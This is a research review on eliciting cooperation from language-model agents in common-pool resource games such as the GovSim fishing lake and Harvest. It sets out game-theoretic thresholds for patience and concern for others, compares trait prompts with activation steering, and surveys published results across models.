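# Eliciting cooperation from language model agents in intertemporal social dilemmas

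## The dilemma, the agents and the two kinds of intervention

An intertemporal social dilemma is a game of many steps in which selfish acts benefit the individual immediately but harm the whole group later. In overfishing, for example, a crew that catches more fish today earns more, but every crew finds fewer fish next season. Researchers now put language model agents into these games. These agents are programs in which a large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot, chooses every action. Groups of them often exhaust the shared resource. One proposed way to make them cooperate longer is to focus the model on future consequences, either by adding text to its prompt (the written input it responds to) or by changing its internal activations while it generates an answer.

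### A lake with five fishers

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) use a simulation called GovSim, in which five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the start of each month, each fisher privately decides how many tons to take. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody catches anything again. The game lasts at most twelve months. When the requests add up to more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one unit at a time, at random, among fishers whose requests have not yet been filled.

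If each fisher takes 10 tons, 50 remain and double to 100, so the second month starts like the first. This can go on indefinitely, and over twelve months each fisher lands 120 tons. If each takes 20, they empty the lake in the first month and get only 20 tons each. Taking slightly too much does nearly as much damage. At 12 tons each, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 to 40, the fishers empty the lake in the third month, and each ends with about 32 tons.

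The sustainability threshold is the most a group can take in one round without leaving a smaller stock for the next. If the lake holds $h$ tons and the fish left after the catch double, the threshold is the largest total catch $x$ for which $2(h-x) \ge h$, which is half the stock. That is 50 tons when the lake is full and 30 when it holds 60.

The lake is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that regrows and that anyone may draw on, but where each unit taken leaves less for the others. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, give the economists' explanation of why such resources are overused, which is that people keep taking as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their gain from one more unit. If a fisher takes one ton above the sustainable 10, one ton fewer is left to breed, so the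 lake is two tons short next month and the group has to catch two tons less to refill it. Split five ways, that is a loss of 0.4 tons per fisher, so the one who took the extra ton is 0.6 tons ahead, while the group as a whole is one ton behind. A sole owner would bear the full two-ton loss and so would have no reason to take the extra ton. Perolat and colleagues saw the same contrast in an apple-picking game, where a lone learning agent came to harvest sustainably, but a group of learners went through a phase in which they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

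### From one choice to many

In the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The game has four payoffs: $R$ for each player when both cooperate, $P$ for each when both defect, $T$ (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and $S$ (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection ($R > P$), better than being exploited ($R > S$), and better than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited ($2R > T + S$). Players must also have a reason to defect, which may be greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$) or both. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with $R=3$, $T=4$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, involves both greed and fear.

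In a game of this sort, cooperation is a single move. In the lake, no single move is cooperative in itself, because if everyone takes ten tons, a full lake stays full but a lake of 60 tons falls to 20. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation. Their sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game (a game whose state changes from step to step according to what the players do), a set of cooperative policies, and a separate set of defecting ones. $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$ stand for the total reward a player can expect, with later rewards possibly discounted, when the two sides follow policies from those sets. The game is a sequential social dilemma if it has a state from which these totals satisfy the inequalities above.

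Cooperation comes in degrees, so someone has to choose where to divide the two sets of policies. In one of their games, Leibo and colleagues measured how often a player fired a beam that temporarily removes its rival. They set two thresholds on such a measure and leave the policies in between unclassified. For the lake, the natural measure would be the share of the current stock that an agent takes.

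The four-payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replace it with two curves. $R_c(\ell)$ is the average payoff of the cooperators when $\ell$ of the $N$ players cooperate, and $R_d(\ell)$ is the average payoff of the defectors in the same group.

| Condition | Two players | $N$ players |
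|---|---|---|
| All cooperating beats all defecting | $R > P$ | $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$ |
| All cooperating beats being exploited | $R > S$ | $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$ |
| Fear: defecting is better when few cooperate | $P > S$ | $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ for small $i$ |
| Greed: defecting is better when many cooperate | $T > R$ | $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ for large $i$ |

(The term $R_c(0)$ needs a charitable reading, since a group with no cooperators has no cooperators' payoff to average. It makes sense as the payoff of a lone cooperator among defectors.)

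Hughes and colleagues then call a sequential dilemma intertemporal if defection is the best policy in the short run. More precisely, whatever the others do, the policy that earns most over the next $k$ steps must be a defecting one for every sufficiently small $k$. Suppose four fishers take 10 tons each and the fifth takes the other 60, leaving nothing to catch later. In the first month the fifth fisher earns 60 tons instead of the 10 it would have earned by cooperating. It is still ahead after five months, when cooperating would have earned it 50. The two policies are level at six months, and over twelve months cooperating would have earned 120 tons, twice as much as defecting.

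That example also shows that the greed condition is loose, which matters when checking whether a new game is a dilemma. The $N$-player formula compares a defector with the cooperators in the same group, and 60 tons against 10 passes easily. But a self-interested fisher would compare the 60 tons with what cooperating would have brought instead, which is 120 tons over the full year. Hughes and colleagues make this comparison in their Schelling diagrams, which plot $R_d(\ell)$ against $R_c(\ell+1)$, the two payoffs open to the last player when $\ell$ others cooperate. By that test, emptying a well-run lake is a mistake over twelve months, while quietly taking an extra ton pays as long as the group then refills the lake. The fear condition doesn't have this problem. If the other four are going to strip the lake, a fisher who asks for 10 tons gets 10, one who asks for as much as they do gets about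 20, and nothing remains next month either way.

### Taking too much and giving too little

The lake is a commons problem, in which cooperating means taking less from a shared stock. In a public goods problem, it means giving something up now to provide a benefit that everyone will share. Hughes and colleagues built one game of each type. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and that agent gets no reward for cleaning.

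Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) express both types as formulas in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In their commons game with $n$ players and a stock $S$, a restrained player takes $S/2n$ and a greedy one takes $S/n$. With five players and 100 tons, those amounts are 10 and 20 tons. In their public goods game, a player receives $n_c k/n$, where $n_c$ is the number of contributors and $k$ is the factor by which contributions grow, plus 1 if it keeps its own contribution. With five players and $k=2$, everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a player who free-rides while the other four contribute gets 2.6. Each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, which is also each fisher's share of the damage in the lake.

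In the public goods formula, players receive their payoffs in the same round, so it describes a social dilemma without a delay. Cleanup is intertemporal because the waste builds up, and the apples return, over many steps. The two types of dilemma also require opposite changes in behaviour, so an intervention that merely made an agent passive would look like cooperation in Harvest and like free-riding in Cleanup.

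An agent that clears the lake in what it knows is the final month does the group no harm. Willis and colleagues point out that total welfare in their commons game is highest when everyone holds back until the last round and then takes everything. Over twelve months of fishing, this yields 650 tons, compared with 600 if everyone also holds back in the last month.

### How a language model plays

Earlier researchers trained their agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program begins with more or less random actions and adjusts them according to the rewards that follow. Perolat and colleagues note that standard game theory no longer yields predictions once a game has realistic space and time, and Hughes and colleagues trained cooperative and defecting policies for Harvest and Cleanup because they could not derive them analytically. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation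 in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained two policies for each game, one on the agent's own reward and one on the sum of both players' rewards, with a rule for switching between them when the partner cheated. Every game required a new round of training, which took 40 million steps in one of Leibo and colleagues' experiments. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) lists further difficulties, including credit assignment (tracing a late loss to the act that caused it) and constant change in the other learners.

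A language model can play these games from a text description. In the lake game, the prompt contains a fisher's name for the model, the rules, the price of fish, a worked example of one month, the agent's memories, and a question about how many tons it will catch. The model writes some reasoning and then a number. The program collects a number from each of the five agents in this way, updates the stock and starts the next month. More elaborate games follow the same cycle. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a text view of the 11 by 11 squares around it, its recent steps and its own notes, and requires one action in a fixed format. An agent that gives an invalid reply stays where it is.

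The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, stay the same throughout. Whatever an agent knows about this particular lake and these particular neighbours, it knows from the text in front of it. The experimenter therefore chooses the history length, meaning how many past rounds that text includes. (Reinforcement learning has not gone away: *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language model agents in two-player dilemmas of several steps.)

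Small differences in the wording of a baseline prompt can introduce part of the treatment. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, compare their treated agents with a self-interested baseline agent whose stated motivation is "earning as much reward $ as possible". In Piatti and colleagues' prompt, the fishers' goal is to optimize income "in the long run over many months". Piatti and colleagues' wording already directs the agents toward the future, so an intervention probably has less to add.

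### Changing the words or changing the hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text, drawing on the positions before it. These vectors are called hidden states, or activations. The model uses the top layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

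A prompt changes the tokens that enter at the bottom. The hidden states change as well, but only through the model's ordinary processing of the new words. Activation steering leaves the words alone and alters the hidden states directly. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, write the basic operation as

$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha v,$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $v$ is a fixed steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. To find $v$, a researcher usually runs the model on texts that differ in the quality of interest, records the hidden states, and computes a direction from them. The weights do not change, and setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model.

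Nguyen and colleagues based both interventions on the Consideration of Future Consequences scale, a psychological questionnaire. Five of its twelve statements describe a person who attends to distant outcomes, and the other seven describe a person who attends to immediate ones. For the trait prompt, which tells the agent what kind of decision-maker it is, they rewrote the statements in the second person and placed one set or the other in the agent's instructions under the heading "Your trait". For steering, they computed vectors from the model's hidden states on the two sets of statements, then added those vectors during play, with no trait text in the prompt.

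Anyone with access to a model can try a trait prompt, but steering requires access to the hidden states, which in practice means a model with downloadable weights. With steering, an experimenter can set the strength and direction of the intervention by changing $\alpha$, which can take any value, positive or negative. A steered agent also receives the same text as the baseline agent, so it cannot simply be following a written instruction to think of the future.

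### The question as an experiment

Nguyen and colleagues tested two interventions, a long-term trait prompt and a steering vector, mainly in a text version of Harvest. They compared groups of agents given one of these interventions with baseline groups given neither, keeping the game, the model, the history length and the instruction to earn as much as possible the same. They measured whether the treated groups sustained the resource for more steps and whether they collected more in total. Both measures are necessary because agents that never harvest would preserve the resource but earn nothing.

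A positive answer would still not identify the cause. An agent may take less because it better predicts how its catch will affect the lake (foresight), because it gives later rewards more weight (patience), or because it gives weight to what the other fishers earn (concern for others). It may also simply take less, whether or not that helps anyone (mere restraint).

Experiments with recent models suggest that the first two possibilities may not be enough by themselves. Guo and colleagues tested teams of five identical agents in a variant of Harvest with hidden rules, using eight models, including GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5. Every team ate the last apple before the 400 steps were up. The Claude agents lasted longest because they worked out that waiting lets apples regrow. After two rounds of play, almost all of them noted that holding back was not worthwhile, since they expected the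 others to strip the trees anyway. Getting an agent to think about the future could therefore make a shared resource run out sooner or last longer, depending on what the agent expects the others to do.

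## What attention to the future should change in theory

A prompt that tells an agent to consider future consequences could change its foresight, its patience, its concern for others, or its beliefs about what the others will do.

Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) treat cooperativeness and patience as distinct traits in people. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, they combined laboratory experiments with field data on fishermen who share open-access fishing grounds. Fishermen who cooperated more in a public goods experiment exploited the grounds less, and so did fishermen who were more patient.

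### How patient a selfish fisher must be

Economists describe patience with a discount factor $d$, a number between 0 and 1. A ton of fish next month is worth $d$ tons now, a ton in two months is worth $d^2$, and so on. Suppose that the game has no fixed end, the lake is full, and four of the five fishers take 10 tons each. If the fifth also takes 10 tons every month, its catches are worth

$$10 + 10d + 10d^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-d}.$$

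A fisher could instead take the 60 tons that the others leave, emptying the lake for good. Cooperating is at least as good when $10/(1-d) \ge 60$, which means $d \ge 5/6$. A fisher with $d = 0.8$ values the steady catch at 50 tons and takes the 60, while one with $d = 0.9$ values it at 100 tons and cooperates.

The same calculation works for $N$ fishers and a lake that holds $K$ tons. Each fisher's sustainable share is $K/2N$, and a defector can take whatever the other $N-1$ leave, which is $K(N+1)/2N$. So cooperation pays when

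$$\frac{1}{1-d} \ge N+1, \quad\text{or}\quad d \ge \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

Two fishers need a discount factor of at least 2/3, and ten need 10/11. A sole owner chooses between 50 tons a month and 100 tons once, so it needs only 1/2. (If the remaining stock multiplies by $g$ each month instead of doubling, the condition becomes $d \ge N/(N+g-1)$. Slow-growing resources demand more patience.)

The derivation assumes that the lake collapses after the grab and that the defector suffers no other punishment. It also considers only one kind of defection, and a patient fisher may still gain from a smaller one. For example, quietly taking an eleventh ton leaves a fisher better off at any value of $d$ if all five fishers then share the burden of refilling the lake. Patience deters this only if the others react, for example by stripping the lake as soon as anyone exceeds 10 tons. Under that threat, the most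 profitable defection is to take all 60 tons at once, so the threshold of 5/6 applies again.

### One equilibrium among many

Game theorists call that threat a grim trigger, and it is the standard way to prove the folk theorem, which concerns games that the same players repeat forever. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any feasible division of the payoffs that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. The lake is not strictly a repeated game, since the stock can change from month to month, but the same reasoning works there.

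Suppose that $d = 0.95$ and the fishers take a total of 50 tons a month in unequal shares. A fisher with a share of $s$ tons could grab $50+s$, so it cooperates if $s/(1-d) \ge 50+s$, which requires $s$ to be at least about 2.6. One fisher could therefore catch 38 tons a month and the other four 3 tons each, and no fisher would gain by taking more. Stripping the lake in the first month is also an equilibrium, however patient the fishers are, because no fisher gains by holding back while the other four take everything.

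The folk theorem thus shows which outcomes can be sustained. It gives no reason to expect that patient players will cooperate, or that they will share fairly if they do. It also does not imply that making players more patient will move them out of a bad equilibrium.

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) reaches a similar result in a model of climate cooperation. If the collapse is severe enough and far enough away, greater patience can turn a tragedy of the commons into a coordination game, in which a player does best to cooperate if the others do. It can even produce a "comedy", in which cooperating is best whatever the others do. Under other conditions, even very patient players remain in the tragedy. The lake becomes a coordination game at $d = 5/6$, given the grim trigger, but it never becomes a comedy, because one fisher's restraint cannot save the lake if the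 other four strip it.

### When everyone knows the last month

All of this changes if the fishers know that the game ends after month 12. They then have no reason to leave any fish in month 12, so selfish fishers all ask for as much as they can and get about 20 tons each. Suppose the lake is full in month 11 and the others take 10 tons each. A fisher who also takes 10 tons gets another 20 in month 12, for a total of 30, while a fisher who takes as much as possible in month 11 gets 60. These totals count month 12's fish at full value, so even a perfectly patient selfish fisher does better by not cooperating in month 11.

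Month 11 is therefore the last month with anything to catch, and the same comparison, 30 tons against 60, applies to month 10. Repeating the step leads back to month 1. This is backward induction, and it implies that the five fishers strip the lake at once and get 20 tons each instead of a possible 120.

Besides a known end date, the argument requires each fisher to be selfish, to expect the others to be selfish, and to expect them to reason in the same way. A fisher who trusts the others to take 10 tons until the end would do better to wait until month 12 to take more, since 10 tons in month 11 and 60 in month 12 add up to 70.

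Better foresight can therefore reduce cooperation. An agent that never thinks about month 12 may go on taking its 10 tons, while one that works backward from it may empty the lake. A prompt about distant consequences could lead an agent to reason this way. *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* reports a milder version of this effect in simulations of resource users. Cooperation lasted longer when users gave the future more weight, but in every simulation it eroded as time ran out, and the resource eventually collapsed.

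Experimenters can avoid a known last month by hiding the number of rounds or by ending the game at random. If a fisher values later fish as much as present ones, a fixed probability of another month replaces $d$, so a probability of 5/6 is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Some later experiments with language models use a probability of 99%, which is far higher.

### Foresight, concern and expectations

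The effect of foresight depends on the mistake it corrects. A fisher with $d = 0.9$ that believes the lake always refills will take 60 tons. Once it learns how the lake works, it will drop to 10, provided it trusts the others to do the same. A fisher with $d = 0.8$ will still take 60 tons after learning that its catch is about to destroy the lake. Agents can also underestimate how much they can safely catch. Piatti and colleagues noticed that some models, including GPT-4-turbo, tended to argue for catch limits below the sustainable one. A better understanding of the lake should make such agents fish more.

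Concern for others lowers the patience that cooperation requires. Suppose that a fisher counts each ton caught by another fisher as $w$ tons of its own. Cooperating is then worth $(10+40w)/(1-d)$. Grabbing is worth $60+40w$, because the other four still land their 10 tons each this month, and all the harm to them comes later. The threshold becomes

$$d \ge \frac{5}{6+4w}.$$

A fisher who values everyone's catch equally ($w=1$) needs a discount factor of at least 1/2 to hold back, the same as a sole owner. A perfect altruist with no regard for the future would therefore still strip the lake. But concern for others can sustain cooperation near a known end, where patience alone can't. In month 11 of such a game, a fisher who does not discount values cooperating at $30+120w$ and grabbing at $60+40w$, so a weight of 3/8 is enough to make it hold back. The same weight deters it from quietly taking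 an eleventh ton.

Some forms of concern for others work even without patience. Hughes and colleagues model guilt in their inequity-averse agents by subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward when it earns more than the others. If one fisher takes 60 tons while the others take 10 each, a penalty of one ton for each ton of the lead cancels the 50-ton advantage in the same month. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system", since the agent no longer has to connect its catch with a loss much later. The penalty would not stop five fishers from stripping the lake in equal shares, because none of them would be ahead.

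Experiments with language models suggest that prompts about other people's interests can lead agents to preserve a resource, even if the prompts don't mention time. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave groups of eight agents a six-cycle version of the lake with random regrowth. Each group had a leader whose persona specified how much it valued its own reward and the group's. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, groups under a prosocial leader survived 5.8 cycles on average and caught about 221 tons, compared with 1.1 cycles and 101 tons under a competitive leader. Altruistic leaders took about 3 tons per cycle, roughly half of what was sustainable, and their groups caught 182 tons. But the leader also wrote the group's fishing policy, so its advice to the others may explain as much of the difference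 as its own restraint.

Expecting others to overfish can undo the effect of patience. Suppose a fisher gives later fish full weight but thinks there is a one-in-five chance each month that the others will strip the lake. If it keeps taking 10 tons a month, it can expect five months of fishing, or 50 tons. If it asks for 60 tons now, it gets them with probability 0.8 and about 20 tons otherwise, for an average of 52, so it asks for the 60. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) similarly argues that a greater risk of human extinction makes a society discount the future more, which weakens its incentive to prevent the disaster.

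Some experimental evidence in people supports this. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) had 430 students play in groups of five, each group drawing on a pool of 100 points. If a group took more than 50 points, its pool would refill only to 70 for the next group. Half of the groups learned that they had a 50% chance of using the same pool again. In the one-round version, 46% of the players with this stake in the future took 10 points or less, compared with 36% of those without it. But when the researchers played a recording of people chatting in a busy cafeteria, players with a stake took more than players without one. Chang and colleagues conjecture that the noise made players feel that many people were sharing the pool, and so doubt that it would last.

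### Why playing alone is informative

Several of these causes can produce the same depleted lake. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had groups of four identical agents draw electricity from a shared reserve that regrows, and calculated how selfish players with different discount factors would use it. When demand exceeded the fastest possible regrowth, the calculations showed players sustaining the reserve at $d = 0.95$ and draining it at $d = 0.90$. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents drained it about as far as selfish players with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92 would. Impatient optimisers would behave this way, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that agents that planned poorly, misunderstood the regrowth or failed to coordinate would have produced the same results.

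One way to separate the causes is to give a single agent the whole lake. *Like a jar of flies?* distinguishes an individual trap, in which a person enjoys something now and suffers for it later, from a collective trap, in which others suffer. A sole owner faces only the individual trap. It has nobody to care about or distrust, so more foresight or patience can improve its fishing, but a change in its concern for others or its expectations about them cannot. A known last month doesn't undermine its restraint either, because taking 50 tons in month 11 and 100 in month 12 beats taking 100 at once for any $d$ above 1/2.

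People can overexploit a resource even when they manage it alone. In the experiment reported in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. On average they built up 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. Since they had no rivals, they probably misjudged how the stock would respond.

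The table gives the predictions for the lake, starting from a selfish fisher. The group columns assume five fishers. The row for mere restraint covers an agent that has simply become reluctant to take fish.

| What changes | Sole owner | Group with no known end | Group with a known last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Catch moves toward 50 tons a month, from above or below | Holds back only if patient and trusting enough | May strip the lake sooner |
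| Patience | Holds back from $d = 1/2$ | Holds back from $d = 5/6$, if it trusts the others | No effect if all expect each other to be selfish |
| Concern for others | No effect | Required $d$ falls from 5/6 toward 1/2 | Can hold back even in month 11, from $w = 3/8$ |
| Trust in the others | No effect | Holds back if $d$ is at least 5/6 | Holds back until the last month, then takes 60 tons |
| Mere restraint | Takes too little and leaves fish at the end | Takes less, even when the stock does not need it | Leaves fish at the end |

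An improvement in solo play is good evidence that an intervention has affected foresight or patience, but a lack of improvement is harder to interpret. If an intervention raised an agent's discount factor from 0.7 to 0.9, the agent would start to cooperate in a group of five, but its solo fishing would stay the same because 0.7 is already above the sole owner's threshold of 1/2. Testing solo play in a lake where the stock grows more slowly solves this problem. If the remaining stock grows by only 20% a month, the sole owner's threshold is $1/1.2$, or 5/6, the same as the threshold for a group of five in the original lake.

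Solo play does not separate foresight from patience, but asking the agent to predict next month's stock can, since a more patient agent should catch less without predicting any better. Piatti and colleagues asked their models questions of this kind outside the game. Scores on a test of how the lake works accounted for 69% of the variation in survival time between models, and scores on a test that also required a guess about the others' catches accounted for 82%. Stronger models probably do better on both tests and in the game, so these correlations cannot show which ability sustained the fish stock.

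## Choosing an environment

Researchers have tested language model agents in many games besides the lake, but some suit this experiment poorly. For example, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no resource that can run out. The standard lake can also be a poor fit, because some recent models already cooperate in it without help.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues built Harvest and Cleanup for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In both games, five agents walk around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back on an empty square depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 5% with three or more apples, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. An empty square therefore takes about 20 steps on average to regrow an apple if three or more remain nearby, and about 200 if only one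 does. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, waste appears in a river with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the water. The chance of new apples falls in a straight line as the waste builds up and reaches zero at 40%, which is where the game starts. (The appendix gives this chance as $0.125x$ and calls $x$ the saturation of the river. Taken literally, that would make apples grow faster in dirtier water, so anyone rebuilding the game should let $x$ stand for how clean the river is.)

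Harvest and Cleanup both have a delay between a selfish act and the harm it causes, but the damage can be permanent only in Harvest, since agents can clear the river in Cleanup at any time. Neither game has a known best score. In both, agents can fine each other with a beam that takes 1 point of reward from the user and 50 from the target. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, agents that disliked earning less than others kept the Harvest orchard alive by fining them, and the group lost a large part of its reward to the fines. A prompt about the future could also preserve the apples through fines, without any agent choosing to hold back.

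In a grid world, a language model has to read the map and navigate as well as decide whether to cooperate. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for simulated kitchens and households, where a team may do badly because it failed to coordinate or because it could not handle its surroundings. Grid worlds are therefore better for testing whether an effect found in a simpler environment still holds than for looking for the effect in the first place.

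### Common Harvest as text

*Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* reduces the Harvest map to two regions, which two agents share. Each region holds at most 5 apples, and each apple is worth 5. At every step, an agent moves to region 1, moves to region 2, collects an apple or waits. It sees only the region it is in. One apple grows back in a region at each step with a probability equal to the number of apples left there divided by 5, so a region with 4 apples regrows one with probability 0.8 and an empty region stays empty. The game ends after 50 steps, or earlier if both regions are empty.

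These rules are simple enough to work out what different strategies earn. Assume that both regions start full, that apples regrow after the agents have picked, and that each agent stays in its own region. An agent that picks at every step takes the region from $n$ apples to $n-1$, and one grows back with probability $(n-1)/5$. The region therefore spends $5/(6-n)$ steps at each level on average, and the agent picks

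$$\frac{5}{1}+\frac{5}{2}+\frac{5}{3}+\frac{5}{4}+\frac{5}{5}\approx 11.4$$

apples before the region is bare. Between them, two greedy agents earn about 115. If they start in the same region and strip the two together, they get only about 12 apples, worth 60, and the game is over in seven or eight steps.

Regrowth is fastest when 4 apples are left. An agent that waits until its region is full before each pick collects about 0.8 apples per step, or 40 over the game. Two such agents earn about 400, and picking freely in the last few steps adds roughly 10 more. The best play therefore earns about four to seven times as much as greedy play, a gap large enough for an intervention to have a measurable effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that their self-interested baseline agents, running on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, exhausted the apples early.

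By the same calculation, the two-agent version is a weak test of cooperation if each agent keeps to its own region, because each then bears all the losses from its own overharvesting. Better foresight would be enough to save the apples, and the dilemma would return only when one agent entered the other's region. The nine-agent version is closer to a true commons. It has two regions of 10 apples each and lasts 200 steps. Regrowth peaks at 0.9 apples per region per step, so each agent can sustainably take about one apple every five steps, while nine greedy agents can strip both regions in three to five steps.

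### GovSim and its default results

Piatti and colleagues wrote three scenarios with the same arithmetic, one of which is the lake. In the pasture scenario, shepherds decide how many sheep to graze on 100 hectares. Each sheep eats one hectare of grass a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In the pollution scenario, factory owners share a river. Each pallet of widgets pollutes 1% of the water, and the remaining clean water doubles. In all three, the agents harvest privately, the program reveals how much each agent took, and the agents talk freely before the resource regrows.

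*Kant-Q* (2026) describes a simplified GovSim fishery for reinforcement learners that choose from a table of stock levels. The calculated optimum is 10 tons each from a full lake, and an algorithm that learns a single action for all agents found it. Agents trained with two standard algorithms asked for 42 to 48 tons and destroyed the lake in the first month. Their discount factor was 0.9, above the 5/6 that cooperation requires, so patience alone did not lead them to the cooperative equilibrium.

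Piatti and colleagues tested language models in 2024, and most did badly. They ran each model 15 times, five in each of three stories. GPT-4o did best, with 53.3% of runs lasting all twelve months and an average catch of 66 units per agent out of a possible 120. Claude 3 Opus followed with 46.7% of runs, GPT-4-turbo with 40%, Qwen-110B with 20% and GPT-4 with 6.7%. The other eight models in the main results never reached the twelfth month, and seven of those lasted 1.3 months or less on average. Since the agents harvest before they first talk, a group that collapses in the first month has had no chance to negotiate. The fishery variant in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by starting with a round of talk without fishing.

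Newer models vary widely. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight of them five times each in a fishery where an agent also needs 7 tons per round to survive. An agent can cover a shortfall from its savings, but leaves the game permanently once they run out. The table gives the results for groups that could talk but not pass laws.

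| Model | Runs lasting 12 rounds | Runs lasting 12 rounds in which nobody starved | Catch as share of sustainable maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 87% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 56% |
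| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 59% |

With five runs per model, a single run can account for a 20-point difference. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted only 2.6 rounds on average, while GPT-5.4 Mini never lost the lake. GPT-5.4 Mini's score of 70% is what five agents would get by each taking exactly the required 7 tons, so the agents may have based their catch on the living requirement. Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way from Haiku. Its groups never took more than the lake could replace, but on average fewer than two of the five agents survived to the end.

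How long a group lasts depends on the story as well as the model. Yuan and colleagues removed the conversation and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B play 50 games in each story. With a plain reasoning prompt, the groups lasted 46.5% of the twelve rounds in the fishery, 21.3% in the pasture and 11.7% in the pollution story, or about 5.6, 2.6 and 1.4 months. Yuan and colleagues call this percentage "survival", but it is not comparable with Piatti and colleagues' figure, which is the share of runs that reach the end. The stock grows the same way in all three stories, so the gap must come from how the model interprets each description. Piatti and colleagues saw a similar gap, and suggest that the fishery is easier because the other stories require reasoning about two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

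### When the baseline leaves no room

If the baseline groups all last twelve months and catch as much as possible, treated groups can only match them or do worse, so a finding of no effect would not show whether the intervention can improve cooperation. GPT-5 is the clearest case of this ceiling problem. In the plain common-pool game of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which also runs for twelve rounds, GPT-5 sustained the resource in every run and scored the maximum for efficiency.

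GPT-5.4 Mini groups already have a 100% survival rate, but they could catch 15 more tons a month without harming the lake. They can therefore improve only by fishing more. An intervention that made these agents more cautious would lower their income without raising survival.

A ceiling may also explain some differences between models. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements to GovSim prompts about how the agents regard, trust or influence each other. In groups of five, wholly positive statements left GPT-4.1 close to its baseline score but helped Llama-3.3-70B substantially in several set-ups. GPT-4.1 may have had less room to improve, or it may respond less to such statements. Readers need the baseline scores as well as the changes to tell which.

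The share of runs that reach the end can also have a floor effect, staying at zero despite a large change in behaviour. Suppose an intervention cuts each fisher's catch from 20 tons to 11, which removes nine-tenths of the overfishing. The stock starts the first four months at 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the fishers empty the lake in the fourth month instead of the first, so still no run reaches the end.

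Experimenters can make the lake harder when a model does too well. Faulkner and colleagues used eight agents and multiplied the remaining stock each cycle by a random factor between 1 and 3. Without a leader, no GPT-4o group survived all six cycles. With 20 agents, every leaderless GPT-4.1 group destroyed the resource in the first cycle, so the task went from too easy for the model to too hard. Rehm shrank the lake's capacity from 100 tons to 65. This lake can supply just enough for five agents over twelve rounds if they build up savings while fish are plentiful. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had a perfect record in the standard lake, failed in this one in round eight of every run.

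That shrinking lake is an attractive test of foresight because an agent has to prepare for a shortage before it arrives. Rehm's harshest version, in which capacity falls to 56 tons, is less suitable because the catch alone can't feed all five agents, however wisely they fish. A failure to keep everyone alive therefore isn't evidence of short-sightedness.

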